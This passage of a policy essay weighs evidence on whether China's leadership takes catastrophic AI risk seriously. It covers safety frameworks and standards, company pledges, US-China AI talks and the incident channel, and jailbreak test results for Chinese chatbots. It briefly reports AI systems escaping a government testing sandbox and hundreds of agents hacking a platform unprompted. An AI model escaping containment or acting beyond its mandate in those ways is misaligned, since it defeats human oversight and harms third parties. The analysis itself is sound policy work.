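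The experts' risk categories had thus reached Xi's speechwriters within a year. This is better evidence that the leadership is listening to the experts than another mention of human control would have been. TC260 in turn put Xi's list of monitoring, warning and emergency response into the principles of version 3.0 of the Framework, so those lines add almost no evidence for an analyst who has already counted his speech.

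### From guidance to duties

Chinese regulators can turn guidance into rules quickly. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and by October 2025 some standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Version 2.0 has five grades, from low to "extremely serious", based on how a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates. It leaves each industry's regulators to decide what consequences, if any, a grade has.

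The state has moved more slowly on dangerous capabilities. In version 1.0, TC260 proposed registering AI systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning power. This proposal was among its easiest to check and would have covered powerful models regardless of their use. Two years later, the analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that a company's obligations still depended mainly on whether it offered a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Releasing a model for download may not count as offering such a service. Regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that do offer one, but independent evaluators have no legal right to follow a model's training from inside the laboratory, which Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed allowing.

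The tests that companies run before launching a chatbot mostly cover dangers other than catastrophic risk. In a technical document of February 2024, TC260 asked for a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, chiefly banned content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. The national standard that followed, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and has the prefix GB/T, which marks a recommended standard. According to The Straits Times, developers can choose whether to hire a third party to assess their models.

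A Chinese official has admitted that testing of AI models is inadequate. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre told 央广网 that regular professional tests of models' safeguards were urgently needed, along with tests for contaminated training data and for back doors in open-source components. His remark is more credible than praise for the testing system would be, because he works for the regulator that runs it.

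Rules for AI agents have advanced furthest. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar, told CCTV News that agents' actions online now have effects in the physical world. The May 2026 guidelines mention "operational loss of control". TC260 then published a practice guide on using agents safely in July and opened consultation on another, about developing them, in September. Neither guide is mandatory. China is also drafting a mandatory agent standard, which Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, told Outlook India would be the first of its kind in the world. If the final version still covers AI systems acting beyond human control, it will be the first legally binding Chinese text to address that subject directly. Until then, enforceable Chinese rules mostly cover dangers that a regulator can see in a product's content, labels or data.

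The missing rules are not yet strong evidence of indifference. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past a British government testing sandbox only in August 2026, and writing a national standard takes longer than a few weeks. If Chinese models keep doing this and regulators still issue only guidance, the evidence of indifference will be stronger.

### What Chinese companies promised

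In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments that a national industry alliance had drawn up. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about what the models could do. One Chinese developer, Zhipu, had signed similar international commitments in Seoul that May.

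About a year after the Chinese pledge, Colville found that he could still get dangerous instructions from DeepSeek's and Alibaba's chatbots with a simple, well-known method that OpenAI had blocked long before. In September 2025, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models using a common technique for getting round safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The centre belongs to a government that competes with China, and Colville is a critic of Chinese AI policy, but DeepSeek's own technical papers also report successful attacks at up to three times the rate of comparable models. DeepSeek had therefore kept its promises to look for weaknesses and to be open about them, then released the model anyway. It said that a separate "risk control system" had solved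 the problem, but Colville's tests of its website suggest otherwise.

Weak safeguards are evidence about the Chinese government only if it could have required better ones. It probably could have, since the same companies make their chatbots avoid subjects the party considers sensitive. Money may also partly explain why safeguards are weak. Zhao points out that when funding depends on growth, companies have a reason to release products sooner.

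But a company's product safeguards are a poor measure of how worried its government is. By that measure, OpenAI's safeguards would show that Washington was more worried than Beijing, although Colville himself describes the United States as having little or no AI regulation. Binding rules don't guarantee careful conduct either. China already had several standards for self-driving vehicles in 2025 when a test car belonging to Hello Auto, which had entered the business only that June, ran over two pedestrians in Hunan.

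### The same test in Washington

American agencies have treated AI as a potential danger, though a Chinese analyst who relied on President Trump's posts of September 2026, with their talk of scams and conspiracies, would conclude that the government sees none. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Within about a week of the posts, the United States had proposed that Washington and Beijing notify each other of certain AI incidents, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had named uncontrollable agents as a subject the two governments needed to discuss.

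Federal testing is better evidence of concern than the posts, because it takes money and skilled staff, and a government that saw no danger would have little reason to do it. But the Action Plan relied on developers' cooperation and gave the centre no power to stop a release. Some of the testing also serves competition with China, as the DeepSeek evaluation did. The quality of the tests is also a problem. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) warns that advanced AI is exposing the limits of today's testing and of how the United States governs new risks. The test for the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of October 2026, as for the Chinese companies' pledge, is whether outsiders can tell when a signatory breaks it and whether the signatory then faces any consequences.

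Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China's system for evaluating the most serious AI risks lagged behind the American one. Someone who compared only Xi's speeches with Trump's posts would have ranked China ahead.

### Where the main accounts fall short

Colville thinks outsiders should expect "China first, not safety first" when safety conflicts with national strategy. He points to open models, which Chinese companies and industry associations have long known criminals can misuse. A real solution would probably make the models less accessible, and Xi has promised the world more open-source cooperation. Colville's account explains the weak safeguards and the missing duties better than any other. It doesn't explain as well why a study guide for party officials would say that safety must not be sacrificed for development, or why TC260 would publicise the weaknesses of open models. If the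 Framework's main purpose were to win foreign trust, the government would have had a strong reason to fix safeguards that foreigners can defeat in five minutes.

Tse, of Concordia AI, holds that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". This agreement is real and explains why parts of version 3.0 resemble Western reports on model testing. But foreign governments want to know China's priorities, and agreement among experts doesn't explain why TC260's proposal to register powerful systems has led to so little while labelling standards came into force within a year. Concordia promotes cooperation on AI safety, so it also has some reason to emphasise what the two sides share.

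Sheehan and Singer see the Framework as a practical guide for Chinese officials and engineers. They think its growing detail may give substance to talk about safety that had been mostly symbolic, but they also say that China puts development ahead of risk "in both rhetoric and practice". Their account fits the evidence best, because it allows the drafters to be sincere without assuming that the leaders share their priorities. It is weakest in predicting that China would probably turn the guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States. The prediction has held for labels and may soon hold for agents, but the main instruction to developers on weapons knowledge, the danger that the drafters described most fully in 2025, is still a recommendation from 2024.

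## Do calls for cooperation show willingness to accept limits?

Chinese developers face few enforceable duties related to catastrophic risk, but their government might still accept such duties jointly with a rival. Chinese leaders call for international cooperation in almost every major speech on AI, and American officials now sometimes do too. How much we can infer from these calls about either government's willingness to accept limits depends on what the speakers offer.

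### Five things a government can offer

- Talks. Officials agree to meet and exchange views.
- Information. Each government tells the other things it would not otherwise learn, such as that a model from one of its companies has broken into a foreign network.
- Shared standards. Governments agree on definitions, grades of risk or test methods, and each applies them at home.
- Verification. A government lets outsiders check what its laboratories do, for instance by counting the chips in a data centre.
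- Binding limits. A government gives something up, such as the right to train models above a certain size, and faces a penalty if it breaks its word.

A government with no intention of restraining itself can easily agree to talks, which take up a few officials' time and make it look responsible. Sharing information is harder, because an honest report of an accident embarrasses a company and may reveal what its models can do. Accepting verification would be good evidence of intent, because a government that planned to cheat would have strong reason to refuse it. Binding limits usually constrain a government most, but only if others can check that it complies. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons had no verification, so a dishonest government could have joined it as readily as an honest one.

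The Bletchley Declaration, which China and the United States both endorsed at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, mainly offers talks and shared information. The governments recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to meet again, and they encouraged developers to be more open and to help create safety tests. Each government remained free to choose its own policies. On the second day of the summit, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to work together on testing models before and after release. China was not in the group, but its absence doesn't show that it would have refused, because Britain had reserved some sessions for like-minded countries.

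Whether a state signs an AI summit declaration is weak evidence of whether it is willing to accept limits. China signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The United States and Britain declined, although Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit.

China's own Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 goes slightly further on paper. It calls for testing systems according to their level of risk and supports discussions at the United Nations about an international body for AI. It also opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, a reference to American chip controls, so its most concrete restriction would fall on the United States. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 adds proposals for sharing information about safety threats and grading risks, but it doesn't require any government to report anything or provide for inspections.

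Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at the conference where China released the Action Plan, and the organization's founding agreement was signed a year later. Such a body could one day run inspections or set limits. According to Asia Times (2026), China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, at the July 2026 conference in Shanghai.

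Between 2023 and 2026, China's proposals became more detailed about information and standards, and they gained an institutional base in a new organisation. None of the proposals includes verification or a binding limit on Chinese AI.

### Two accounts of one summit

Talks between two governments offer a better test than either government's own proposals, because each side publishes its version of what happened. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two readouts and concluded that Washington had advertised deals and Beijing a doctrine, that of a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May bases this relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". By September, Chinese officials were listing "respect" before fairness and reciprocity.

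Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun called communication with Washington on AI "integral" to the relationship of strategic stability. Tying the talks to the broader relationship suggests China is serious about them, but it also gives Beijing grounds to suspend them if it feels Washington has shown it too little respect on another matter, such as Taiwan.

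The May announcement was also less firm than it sounded. On 19 May, Guo said the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). But The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that the idea was discussed in May and not formalised. The first session took place on 20 September, about four months after the summit and well outside Bessent's timetable.

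Five days later, as Xi's visit to Washington ended, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the presidents had not reached a formal AI agreement. Within hours the White House published a fact sheet that listed an AI dialogue, and China published its own list of outcomes the next day. The table shows both documents' passages on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes most of them side by side.

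| Point | White House fact sheet | Chinese outcomes list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Uses "AI" |
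| What counts as an incident | Not stated | Not stated |
| Limits on models or developers | None | None |

The difference between "by" and "in" probably means little. Read strictly, only the American wording allows an earlier meeting, but two teams working quickly could easily have chosen different prepositions. The date matters more because it is one of the few parts of either passage that outsiders can check. Both governments also referred to the "next" exchange, which shows that they counted the 20 September session as the first.

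The disagreement is clearer over the White House's claim about "super intelligence." Trump's own version was weaker, saying only that Xi "seemed to like" the term. Asked by a reporter, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China "respects the US side's wording" and that all sides should seek consensus as the technology evolves, NDTV Profit reported.

The spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the agreement. A denial would have embarrassed Trump on the day Xi flew home, and a confirmation would have committed China to a term that usually has a much stronger meaning. The reply suggests that China wanted to preserve the goodwill of the summit, and it is hardly evidence about AI. The American wording is no better as evidence, since Trump told reporters that he dislikes the word "artificial" because it "means it's fake", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety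 channel*.

When two governments describe the same meeting, the points in both accounts are the safest guide to what they agreed, while a point in only one account is better evidence of what that government wanted. In September both governments confirmed a dialogue, a second session around November and a channel for reporting incidents. These amount to talks and a promised way to exchange information, and neither government mentioned what it would have to report.

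On 24 September, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said that the first AI dialogue had taken place "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", a detail missing from the quoted passages, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead their countries' trade talks, chaired it. Economic negotiators can trade a promise about AI for a lower tariff or a chip licence, which would suit a government that mainly wanted such concessions. But the trade talks were already in their eighth round, and the two governments may just have used the channel that was working.

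### The incident channel at the end of November

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the channel. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports him as saying that either government should be able to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. He also expected the November talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary listed neither subject.

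By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what the other side should do when it received one. These gaps could make the channel useless in the cases that matter most. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being told to. If American agents did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion is not deliberate.

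A telephone line also helps only if somebody answers. After American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. AI adds a further difficulty, because the first people to learn of an incident will often work for a company. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told The Straits Times that the plan lacked a role for the private sector.

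The most specific Chinese suggestions came from a less official source. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, cited people involved in the negotiations and set out three possible aims for November. The two countries could define a "major risk" and decide which behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They could agree on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. They could also bring more countries into the discussion. The article added that failing to report should have consequences, which would make reporting a binding duty rather than just a channel for information.

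Neither government has endorsed this, and the idea comes from an account that relies on unnamed negotiators, so Beijing could later drop it. But it overlaps with an American aim. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reported that Bessent told CNBC he wanted protocols "so both sides can agree on what the leading AI dangers are". An agreed list of dangers would be a shared standard, and both sides seem to want one.

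Xi and Trump spoke in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Chinese readout included a promise of more cooperation on AI but didn't describe the channel. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that the two governments had confirmed the next AI session for 27 November, again under the trade mechanism. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri was already proposing, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, that the dialogue move on to what developers must do before they release a system. The public record doesn't establish whether the session took place on the 27th, and at the end of the month the channel still had no published staff, threshold or procedure.

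The Shenzhen meeting is also harder to interpret than the one in September, because for days afterwards the White House published no readout to compare with China's. American officials gave interviews instead. Bessent said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this.

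### Setting the words against conduct

The United States has been open about the limits it won't accept. On the day the September lists came out, Trump told reporters the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said China wanted to stop American progress. He put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and said he was "not looking to open it up". In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but also said the technology had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it".

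Trump's remarks are fairly good evidence that the United States is unwilling to accept a binding international limit. He made the first of them immediately after a friendly summit, when a president who wanted credit for cooperation would have had a reason to stay vague. But his domestic audience likes to hear that America is ahead, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if he had lost something by speaking.

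The refusal covers limits shared with other countries, not every kind of control. In December the White House set deadlines with six companies that had signed its domestic AI accord. They agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Accepting audits at home may eventually make it easier for the US government to compare results with China, but it has not offered to let China see them.

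Export controls are the conduct most relevant to the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. The rule costs American chipmakers sales, so it is a costly signal that Washington wants to keep its lead.

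The rule's date doesn't show that the offer of an incident channel was insincere. A country can try to stay ahead of a rival and still want to know when the rival's AI system has gone wrong. American officials also disagreed about the controls. Bessent had complained about delays at the Commerce Department, and Trump had put off tougher limits, saying he didn't want to "insult China just before you get there". Chinese analysts would be mistaken to read the date as a deliberate message from the whole government.

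China objected at once. On 17 November, Guo accused the United States of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", a remark Global Times repeated in *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. On 19 November, Xi still asked Trump for closer coordination on AI safety. The Chinese readout of their meeting left out AI chips, though Xi said the two countries should manage disagreements they couldn't yet resolve.

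The complaint about chips recurs in Chinese texts on cooperation from the 2023 Initiative onwards, and it suggests which kind of limit China would find hardest to accept. Freezing the size of both countries' models today would preserve the United States' lead, while requiring both to keep AI agents from changing their own goals would give neither much of an advantage. If China refused a freeze, that would therefore not show that it refuses limits in general.

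Some Chinese experts oppose slowing AI development but accept some limits on it. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that, at a forum in Hong Kong in early December, several experts rejected new calls for a slowdown from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. Gao Wen, the laboratory director who once lectured the Politburo on AI, said that development came before everything else, but that restrictions should apply to systems that could exceed the bounds of their design or change their goals on their own. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, compared AI to civil aviation, which has continued to build better aircraft under safety standards and compulsory incident reporting.

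Neither of them can commit the Chinese government. Their remarks suggest, though, that an American proposal for compulsory incident reports would find support among Beijing's advisers, while a proposal for a pause would meet opposition even from people who take the danger seriously.

### Why does China ask for cooperation?

Outsiders have offered at least four explanations for China's calls, and a different American policy follows from each.

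Shared fear is the most hopeful sign. After the May summit, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials had first dismissed Anthropic's Mythos model as American hype and then grown worried. They feared American firms could build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. Lee thought this gave Beijing a real incentive to agree on rules about misuse and crisis communication.

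But Lee was describing fear of American AI. A government with this fear would want warnings from Washington, restraint in cyberattacks and perhaps access to the same tools for its own defence. It would have a reason to limit Chinese models only if it feared them too. Xi's remarks at the two autumn summits don't show which fear he has. Besides his usual calls for human control, he proposed in September guarding together against "the misuse or malicious use of AI".

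Of the four explanations, Trump's, that China wants to slow the leader, fits the evidence worst. If he were right, Beijing should have welcomed Dario Amodei's call in September to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Praising it would have added to the pressure on American companies, with no downside for Beijing. Chinese officials and state media attacked it instead. Amodei's support for chip restrictions gave them a separate reason to attack it, but a government whose main aim was to slow the United States could have endorsed the slowdown while rejecting the restrictions. The experts in Hong Kong passed up a similar opportunity in December.

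China may also be seeking the support of developing countries. That would explain why Chinese officials keep calling the United Nations the main channel, why Xi's pledges consist of training places and weather warnings, and why so many of China's partners come from the global South. It doesn't explain a private incident line with Washington, which offers developing countries nothing. This motive probably explains where and how China makes its proposals better than it explains the safety proposals themselves.

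The remaining explanation is that China wants relief from export controls. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argued that China badly needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was Xi's best hope of doing so. On this view, AI safety is another subject on which Xi can be agreeable to Trump.

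China's behaviour over chips complicates the argument. The Trump administration had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to some Chinese companies, but Beijing held up the purchases. According to Lee, officials were debating whether the chips would deepen China's dependence on American technology. In November, Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for the H200, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Nvidia's interim chief executive also said that the company had stopped shipping China its licensed Hopper products, which include the H200. Chinese leaders evidently don't want every chip that Washington is prepared to sell, though they may still want more advanced chips or an end to new controls.

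The talks have also continued through several disputes. On 8 September, three American agencies formally accused six Chinese firms of copying American models, and twelve days later the two governments held their first AI session. In July 2024, by contrast, China suspended arms-control talks with the United States to protest arms sales to Taiwan. If China wanted the AI talks only to get chips, the November rule would have given it an obvious reason to suspend them too.

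Continued requests for coordination after the rule are modest evidence of fear. As an illustration with invented figures, a Chinese government driven mainly by fear might have kept asking 80 per cent of the time. One driven mainly by the wish for relief might have done so 50 per cent of the time, since asking politely is also a way to prevent the next rule. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, so an analyst who thought the two motives equally likely beforehand should put 62 per cent on fear and 38 per cent on relief.

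### CnAISDA, a body with two possible purposes

The same dispute about motive surrounds the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which China launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit. Its leaders describe it as China's version of the AI safety institutes set up by Britain, the United States and others. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents to study the association.

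They found that CnAISDA is a coalition rather than a new agency. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry, and its address and telephone number are both at Tsinghua. The British and American institutes test companies' models, but CnAISDA itself does not appear to test any. Its main job is to represent China in conversations with foreigners.

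A government that wanted a seat at international meetings without burdening its companies would build a body very like this one. Singer and colleagues think the hope of global participation probably explains most of the government's support. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, adds to the suspicion because it has little record in AI safety and may be there to speak for industry.

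The people involved seem to have another motive. They include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Singer and colleagues judge that the experts at the centre of the project are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks and had spent years looking for a way to influence policy. The lack of a test laboratory is also weaker evidence than it seems, because three of CnAISDA's members already test models, though the quality of their work is sometimes unclear.

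Both accounts can be correct, since they describe different people. Scientists who wanted to reduce the risk needed official backing, and officials who wanted to take part in international discussions needed scientists whom foreigners would respect. CnAISDA is therefore decent evidence that concerned experts have access to the government, but only weak evidence that the government shares their concern. It does show some flexibility on China's part, since China normally insists on working through the United Nations and CnAISDA lets it deal directly with foreign safety institutes.

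Singer and colleagues proposed an early test of CnAISDA's influence: whether top leaders would make concrete commitments on the most advanced AI at the Shanghai conference of July 2025. The leaders produced the Action Plan and the proposal for a new organisation. Both were more specific than before about sharing information, but neither bound any Chinese developer. A later test would be whether CnAISDA or one of its members gains the power to examine a Chinese model before its release and to delay that release.

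### Observations that would separate the explanations

The four explanations predict different behaviour in a few situations:

| What outsiders might observe | Shared fear | Slowing the leader | Support from developing countries | Relief from export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China keeps up the talks while chip controls tighten | Likely | Likely | Tells little | Less likely |
| China endorses a pause that binds both countries | Possible | Likely | Tells little | Only in return for chips |
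| China accepts strict terms in private and doesn't advertise them | Likely | Possible | Unlikely | Possible |
| China loses interest once Washington eases the controls | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
| China reports a serious fault in a Chinese model before outsiders find it | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Only in return for chips |

China has so far kept asking for talks and has not endorsed a pause. Together, these facts are some evidence that its main motive is neither to slow the leader nor to get relief from export controls. An easing of those controls would be a better test, but Washington is moving toward tighter ones. Trump has suggested that he might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

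The event in the last row could happen sooner. A Chinese warning about a Chinese model would embarrass a Chinese company, give American officials an argument for tighter controls and earn no public credit, because the channel is private. If a government that feared its own models would send such a warning 30 per cent of the time and any other government 3 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 10, far higher than for any speech about cooperation. American warnings about American models would be equally good evidence about Washington, which has more of the most capable models and so probably more to report. Outsiders might never see this evidence, because neither government has to publish the warnings it sends. Public silence could mean that no serious incident has occurred, that one government has hidden an incident from the other, or that the channel is working as intended.

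## How much is explained by domestic stability and industrial aims?

Governments may keep their warnings to each other secret, but China publishes its domestic rules for AI companies and its goals for the industry. These rules and goals mostly suggest that Chinese officials want an orderly society and a strong industry.

### What the binding rules require

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023, contain the main rules for chatbots and similar services. They apply to any company that offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. The first duty they list is to uphold "core socialist values", the party's official virtues. Companies must keep out content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social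 stability, as well as terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. Further duties cover discrimination, intellectual property, personal data and addiction among children. The Measures do not mention loss of control over AI or weapons of mass destruction.

A company whose new chatbot could influence public opinion or help to mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. It must also label the images and videos its service generates. If the service produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model and report the matter. Regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, order a company to suspend its service, and take technical measures against foreign services that don't comply.

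According to *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter in the annual report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, companies prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe". They also submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model will refuse to answer, roughly half of them about political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. TC260's technical document set a minimum of 2,000 test questions, so reviewers may demand more than the written standard requires.

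*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that companies filed 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. The Measures were in force for less than five months of 2023, so the monthly rate rose by only about 40 per cent. Specialist CAC teams also audited companies, focusing on how their models answered politically sensitive questions. Since September 2025, providers have had to mark AI-generated content with a visible notice and hidden data in the file.

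### What enforcement reveals

A committee can add a danger to a list with little effort, while enforcing a rule takes up inspectors' time and delays products, so enforcement should be the better guide to priorities. The condition that triggers a security assessment is especially informative. A service needs one if it can sway opinion or mobilise people, however weak its model. The Measures exempt a company that builds a far more powerful model but doesn't offer it to the public. A regulator that mainly feared loss of control would want to examine that model early, because it could break into other systems from inside the laboratory, whereas one concerned with what citizens read would have no reason to examine it until the public could use it.

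However, governments find it easier to regulate harms they already know. The CAC began by regulating internet content, and it adapted its existing register of recommendation algorithms for generative AI. A reviewer can judge a chatbot's answer about Taiwan in seconds, but in 2023 there was no agreed test for whether a model would resist being switched off. Chinese models were also well behind ChatGPT, so the drafters had little reason to write rules for models that escape.

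The concessions officials made in 2023 are better evidence, because they partly allow for this difficulty. After scholars proposed changes at roundtables and companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, officials dropped the CAC draft's demand for guaranteed accuracy in training data but kept the duty to uphold core socialist values. No company can guarantee that everything its chatbot writes will be accurate or politically acceptable, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why officials relaxed one demand and kept the other. They were much more willing to give up some accuracy for growth than to give up political control.

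### Does "safety" mean political conformity?

Alex Colville of the China Media Project thinks Western researchers have been too quick to see their own concerns in Chinese talk of AI safety. Scott Singer had interpreted the Chinese companies' safety commitments of December 2024 as a surprising consensus with foreign developers. Colville points out that ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the national standard for generative AI, which puts violations of core socialist values first among its 31 risks. An organisation central to the drafting also helped write sample questions that test whether a model recognises that advocating human rights can threaten state power, and that negative foreign opinion of China can be a security risk.

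Colville then tested three Chinese models by asking them, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The responses from Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and stated that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's model suggested some programmes but also promoted the government's own work. Zhipu regularly sends representatives to international meetings on AI safety, yet its model gave Colville an answer stating that Taiwan had never had a "democratization process".

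Colville shows convincingly that "safety" testing in China includes political conformity, but not that conformity is all officials mean by safety. The first risk listed in the standard isn't necessarily the most important, and some of the others match international ones. Officials who want chatbots to respect the party can also want them to refuse to explain how to spread a disease. Colville himself says that scientists and policymakers are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks. He adds that some Western thinkers count the manipulation of public opinion by authoritarian governments among those risks, and by that definition China's content rules make catastrophe more likely.

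The history in Singer and Sheehan supports the view that a state can care about both content control and catastrophic risks. Before late 2022, AI safety in China largely meant content control. Senior academics and experts close to the government then began to argue that it should also cover catastrophic risks, and the term came to include both. Officials may also have become less anxious about what chatbots say, since a chatbot's political slip reaches one person, while a social media post can reach millions.

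The two meanings would conflict if China tried to agree with other countries on shared safety tests. Foreign governments would not accept questions about loyalty to the party, so Chinese officials would have to leave those questions out. Their willingness to do so would show whether they can treat catastrophic risk as a separate subject.

### Regulation and economic confidence

Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese leaders loosen control over AI when they feel technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods:

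| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5 per cent a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States, or ahead in some areas | Growth of 8.4 per cent in 2021 | Rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, a crackdown on technology companies |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1 per cent in 2022, youth unemployment of 21.3 per cent in June 2023 | Softer generative AI rules, a delay to the national AI law |
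| From early 2025 | Confident again, after DeepSeek | Weak | Labelling rules, alongside a campaign to spread AI |

This account explains how the same government could fine Alibaba $2.8 billion in one period and accept many of the industry's suggestions in the next. It also explains the growing role of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, which was the second of seven bodies to sign the 2023 Measures, after the CAC. The order of signatures partly reflects influence.

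But the pattern is less regular than Singer and Sheehan suggest. They write that technological confidence and economic growth moved together until 2025, but in the first period growth was healthy while leaders thought China was behind in AI. Confidence in the technology therefore predicts the rules better than growth does. Singer and Sheehan also had only four periods to compare.

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, offers another explanation in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert responses. The five-year plan endorses "trigger-based regulation", which means letting a technology develop and stepping in once concrete risks emerge. On this account, officials made rules on deepfakes after deepfakes spread, regardless of the leadership's mood. Both explanations may be partly right. Zhang's is worrying for catastrophic risk, because a government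 that waits for visible harm may act too late if the harm is irreversible.

### What the industrial plans ask for

The State Council's plan of July 2017 set the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Local governments responded with subsidies and research parks. Chinese start-ups' share of global equity investment in AI rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017, although the plan can't have caused all of this rise, since it came out halfway through the year.

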